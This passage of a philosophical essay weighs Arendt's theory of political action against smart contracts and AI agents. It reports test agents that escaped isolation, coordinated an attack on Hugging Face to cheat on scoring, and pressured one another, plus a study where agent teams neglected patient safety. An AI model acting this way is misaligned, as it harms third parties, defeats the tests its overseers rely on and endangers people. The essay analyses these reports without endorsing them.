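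Legal scholars mostly doubt that people can do without the courts. Gerhardt and Thaw, in *Bot Contracts*, see great practical value in avoiding the expense and uncertainty of a lawsuit, but they warn that people lose many of the rights and defences that ordinary contracts give them. Someone who signed because of a lie, for example, can ask a court to set a contract aside, but by then a smart contract may already have paid the liar. Werbach and Cornell (2017), in *Contracts Ex Machina*, conclude that smart contracts won't displace contract law, because its essential role is to provide remedies. A judge looks back at what went wrong and decides what to do about it. Ethereum's users had to improvise a substitute for a judge's decision in five weeks.

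Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, points out that people also use contracts to manage their relationships. They include terms they know no court would enforce, leave others vague on purpose, and choose not to enforce some that they could. For example, a landlord might let a tenant pay a week late every December. They both know he could insist on the date, so his patience is a favour that she may return. If a program collected the rent on the first of the month, he couldn't do her that favour. Levy doesn't dismiss smart contracts altogether, and thinks some of their features might serve fairness. Discretion can be unfair, since a landlord could excuse only the tenants he likes.

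In *Smart Contracts*, O'Hara finds it odd to recommend a contract because it reduces the need for trust, since contracts and promises normally help trust spread. A tenant's neighbours learn something about her when she keeps a promise she could have broken, but if the program wouldn't let her take the money out, they learn only that the program works. In experiments that Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published in 2002, people who had cooperated under binding contracts tended to credit the contracts for each other's good behaviour. When the researchers removed the contracts, trust fell more among these people than among those who had made non-binding agreements.

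This is a good reason not to automate every promise, but it doesn't refute Hobbes. Some groups never build trust because a few members desert in the first week and the rest lose heart. A locked deposit could keep the tenants together through December, and by January they might know each other well enough to rely on promises. Their separate bank account already does part of this job. So automatic enforcement can help a group form, if its members also meet and can change the terms.

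Automatic enforcement does much less for people who deal only with the program. *Amor mundi* (Borren, 2010) explains that Arendt thought Hobbes's state unstable because it leaves its members as solitary as they were before they joined. Borren adds that Arendt was slightly unfair to Hobbes, since his subjects, strictly speaking, contract with one another and not with the ruler. But they agree only to submit, and after that they have little left to do together. Forty tenants who each sent £900 to a program from their own flats would be in a similar position.

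## Can AI systems take part in political action?

Unlike the program that holds the tenants' rent, an AI agent can argue with them about the landlord's latest offer, suggest a different plan, or promise to do something by Friday. If one joined the meetings in the laundry room every week and did all this well, some tenants might begin to treat it as a forty-first member of the strike.

*The Human Condition* gives a fairly clear picture of what makes someone an actor, though Arendt never listed the criteria. An actor is a distinct person among equals. She can begin something new, she shows others who she is by speaking and acting, and she has something at stake in the world she shares with them. Arendt's essay on personal responsibility adds that an actor can answer for what she has done.

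Ohly (2024), in *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, applies Arendt's theory to AI and concludes that language models neither can nor should act politically. He had chatbots in mind, and AI agents have since done things that test his argument more severely.

### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. It meant to keep the agents apart, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how OpenAI's test would be scored so that they could cheat on it.

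The agents gave themselves names. One of them started the message board that most of the others used. An agent that arrived later with the same task became the board's main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents recruited others for risky jobs. They developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, though they still sometimes clashed.

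METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research investigated together. Some details are uncertain because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, but the main facts are clear enough to compare with Arendt's account of an actor.

### A distinct someone among equals

Most of these agents were copies of the same model. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the main model was an internal one at OpenAI, and that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. The agents still had a lot to tell each other because they had worked on different tasks and learned different things. Arendt therefore seems to have been wrong that copies of a single model would hardly need to speak.

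But for Arendt, plurality also means that people see a common matter differently. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out, which suggests that copies can differ in judgement as well as in information. Still, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in quickly.

Ohly thinks copies can't be distinct from one another. A language model develops a different profile with each user, so in his view it differs only from itself. When two copies exchange messages, he argues, it makes no difference to the process whether the model is addressing itself or another, and only the people watching tell the two apart. The message board counts against the claim that only observers make this distinction, since the coordinator reasoned that it should pick a name that would distinguish it from the board's founder. Ohly could answer that a name is only a label,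 and that different names no more make copies distinct than different labels would make two identical bricks distinct.

Equality may be a greater difficulty than distinctness. An assistant normally works for its user under its maker's rules, and either the user or the maker can end the conversation. Counting each member once also works for people only because they can't copy themselves. If the tenants gave the agent a vote, its owner could bring a thousand copies to the next meeting.

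### New results and new beginnings

Ohly argues that AI can't begin anything, because whatever it generates is the effect of its training data and its program. But the same argument might show that people can't begin anything either, since their actions also have causes in their upbringing and their brains. He replies that a child adapts to other people in its own way because it is an individual from the start, whereas a model's profile is only the result of adapting, but here he assumes much of what he needs to show.

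AI can produce new ideas. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Generations of mathematicians had failed to settle it.

Ohly's better point is that, for Arendt, novelty arises among people. A proof is right or wrong regardless of who agrees with it, and its readers can't take it in another direction as neighbours can with a rent strike. But Arendt also saw an element of natality in every human activity that involves initiative, so a mathematician who spends ten years on a problem nobody asked her to solve has begun something. Whether an AI system has done the same would depend on who chose the problem and whether the system could have dropped it for another, not on how surprising the answer was.

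Science complicates this distinction. *The Human Condition* opens with the launch of the first satellite in 1957, an event Arendt thought no other surpassed in importance. In her introduction to the book, Margaret Canovan explains that Arendt saw modern science as "action into nature", which starts processes with consequences nobody can foresee. An AI system's discovery could also start such a process. But that alone would not make the system an actor, since an earthquake can also change a country's politics without being one.

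The message board is a better candidate for a beginning than any proof. Nobody had asked for it, one agent started it, and hundreds of others joined and extended it, which is how Arendt describes action. Some agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, so a sceptic could argue that, with so many agents stuck on impossible tasks, one of them may have been bound to find this way out. But Arendt admired the revolutionary councils, which people had set up again and again, so she couldn't consistently take repetition to show that nobody had begun anything.

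### Who somebody is

Arendt thought that we know who Socrates was much better than who Aristotle was, although Socrates wrote nothing and we have a great many of Aristotle's opinions. Her reason was that we know Socrates's story, and a person's story shows who he is. No one can determine his own story alone, because it depends on what others do in response.

By this standard, we learn little from a chatbot's enormous output about who it is, if it is anyone. Ohly goes further and claims that a list of properties can completely describe one of a chatbot's profiles at any moment, but can never completely describe a person. He may be right, but it is hard to see how anyone could check. METR could tell a story of sorts about the coordinator, which took over another agent's research, decided to delegate and directed a large project. It remains disputed whether this story reveals a "who" or only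 describes a "what".

*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) focuses more on how AI affects the way people show themselves. It looks at people who ask ChatGPT to describe them based on their past conversations. One blogger wrote that the result "sounded like me without being about me". Others post their descriptions online and compare them. One Reddit user remarked that the qualities ChatGPT had listed, such as empathy and thoughtfulness, fitted "basically everyone on Reddit".

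Longo and Kudina think people disclose who they are when they correct, mock and share these portraits in front of others. On this view, ChatGPT is a medium between people, much as a diary or a photograph might be, and doesn't itself appear before them as somebody. Their examples come mostly from blogs and forums, so they can't show how common this is. But the blogger's complaint resembles Arendt's observation that when we try to say who somebody is, we end up listing qualities he shares with others.

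### Something to lose

Arendt wrote that an actor is "never merely a 'doer' but always and at the same time a sufferer". She meant that whoever acts also undergoes other people's responses, painful or not. She thought it takes courage even to leave one's private hiding place and show oneself. A tenant who speaks up for the strike may lose her home or have to pass people on the stairs who think she made a fool of herself. An AI agent that argued for the strike would face neither risk. Its advice could still be excellent, but so could a lawyer's, and the tenants don't count their lawyer as one of the strikers.

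Some agents in OpenAI's test risked their own tasks to gather information for what they called the "collective". Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left, and pressured one by telling it that its score could no longer be saved.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such behaviour. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), which reports on an earlier study, mentions the possibility that apparent loyalty between agents is statistical mimicry of human social behaviour. It also quotes a researcher who thinks "models are just doing weird things". Even if the agents' concern for each other was more than mimicry, a score doesn't give them a stake in a shared world. The tenants care about the boiler because they expect to live with it, and with each other, next winter.

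### Answering for what was done

When a court asks a defendant why he supported a regime, it assumes that the person who supported it is still there to answer. By 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model, so people can't question the coordinator, though they can read the transcripts.

An agent might still take responsibility while it is working, and there is good evidence on how often this happens in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams made up of copies of the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which would kill anyone the program missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.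 The agents had to choose between safety and cost because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, an average of at least $1,080 per patient.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager dividing the work among eight programmers, typically running each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

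Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they did notice that it was missing sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

The explanation worked less well in a second task, where agents built a system for recommending news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. The gap was about 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. Agents in teams again took less responsibility, but this consistently helped to explain the gap for only one model. The study tested only Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts which agents had shirked.

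Neither asking the agents to review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what safety required and make one programmer responsible for the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work. The benefit of putting one programmer in charge fits Arendt's complaint about "rule by Nobody".

This does not disqualify AI agents, since people also leave problems to each other. The researchers compare their results with studies of bystanders in emergencies and of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. But a human safety officer who ignored a fatal fault could lose her job, face the patients' families and remember them for the rest of her life. The programmer agent has a duty only while it is running, and people have to answer afterwards for what it did.

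### Power, strength or force?

Arendt defined power as a human ability, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no power if we take her definition literally. But this leaves open which of her terms best describes the attack.

The agents' behavior partly fits Arendt's concept of force, because many similar agents met the same obstacle and moved in the same direction almost at once. But they also handed out assignments and vetoed a plan, which a natural force like flowing water doesn't do.

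Arendt's term "strength" fits if all the copies count as a single entity. But METR found that the agents on the board reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. To do so, they had to share discoveries and take risks for each other, so their separate abilities don't explain the result.

Power therefore describes how the agents worked together better than either of the other terms. They depended on numbers and organisation, and any agent could change the group's course. When one found a new way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds abandoned what they were doing to pursue it. Their joint effort also faded quickly once they were no longer together. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at about the same time, including all the central coordinators METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply.

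Despite this resemblance, the agents differ from the people Arendt describes. People can desert one another or decide not to, whereas these agents stopped because their runs ended. The agents could hardly disclose who they were to equals they would go on living with, and nobody had to answer for the group. For Arendt, these are good reasons not to call what they had "power". The distinction would have made little practical difference to the staff at Hugging Face, who had to deal with 700 opponents working together.

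### Should people let them in?

Ohly worries that AI could occupy the space for politics without being able to act in it. If a government abolished elections because an AI system could predict people's political wishes, citizens would lose their freedom even if every prediction were correct, because they would no longer be deciding anything together. He also objects to letting the same kind of system reject an application and then handle the appeal. He recommends that people talk politics face to face where they can, and be wary of channels where they can't tell whether they are dealing with a person.

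Ashruf (2025), in *Artificial intelligence through the eyes of Hannah Arendt*, is more hopeful, arguing that the fear of AI is fundamentally a fear of humanity itself and that AI could strengthen participatory democracy. One of the examples is Decidim, a platform on which residents of Barcelona and other cities draft, debate and vote on proposals. This fits much of what Ohly says, because the platform helps citizens act without being presented as a citizen itself.

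The strongest case for admitting AI systems as members comes from outside Arendt's tradition. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) starts from the American philosopher John Rawls's view that anyone with two "moral powers" counts as a full and equal member of society in questions of justice. These powers are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to have and pursue a conception of what is good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad, so an AI system that felt nothing could be a person with claims of its own. Requiring sentience in order to exclude such systems would base political rights on a disputed theory of the mind, which Rawls wanted to avoid.

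Arendt's work offers some support for the view that AI systems can take part in political action. She distinguished the human condition from human nature, and doubted that anyone could define a human nature. So she couldn't easily exclude an AI system merely for lacking some human essence. Her account of who can act also risks being circular. Greek citizens kept slaves out of public life and so gave them no chance to show there who they were. Ohly answers that slaves already belonged to human plurality and that their masters had to ignore this, but people who exclude others seldom believe they are doing so.

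Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think today's systems have the two moral powers, or that future ones will develop them by accident. Engineers would probably have to build them in on purpose. A person also exercises these powers over a whole life, so it is doubtful that a system that runs for a few minutes could be a person. They also don't conclude that artificial persons should have the same rights as human beings, because the two would differ too much in what makes them the same individual over time and in why they cooperate. They want researchers to track how close AI systems are to having these powers, and they want governments and AI companies to decide deliberately whether to create artificial persons.

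This is a good argument about what people might one day owe to AI systems. It leaves open whether people and AI systems could act together, because someone can have a claim to justice without ever joining a strike. To act together with an AI system, the tenants would need one that remained the same individual for years, could lose something if the strike failed, and could refuse its maker's orders to keep a promise to them. The system in the laundry room has none of these qualities. The company behind it could change the system's views overnight, and another copy may be advising the landlord.
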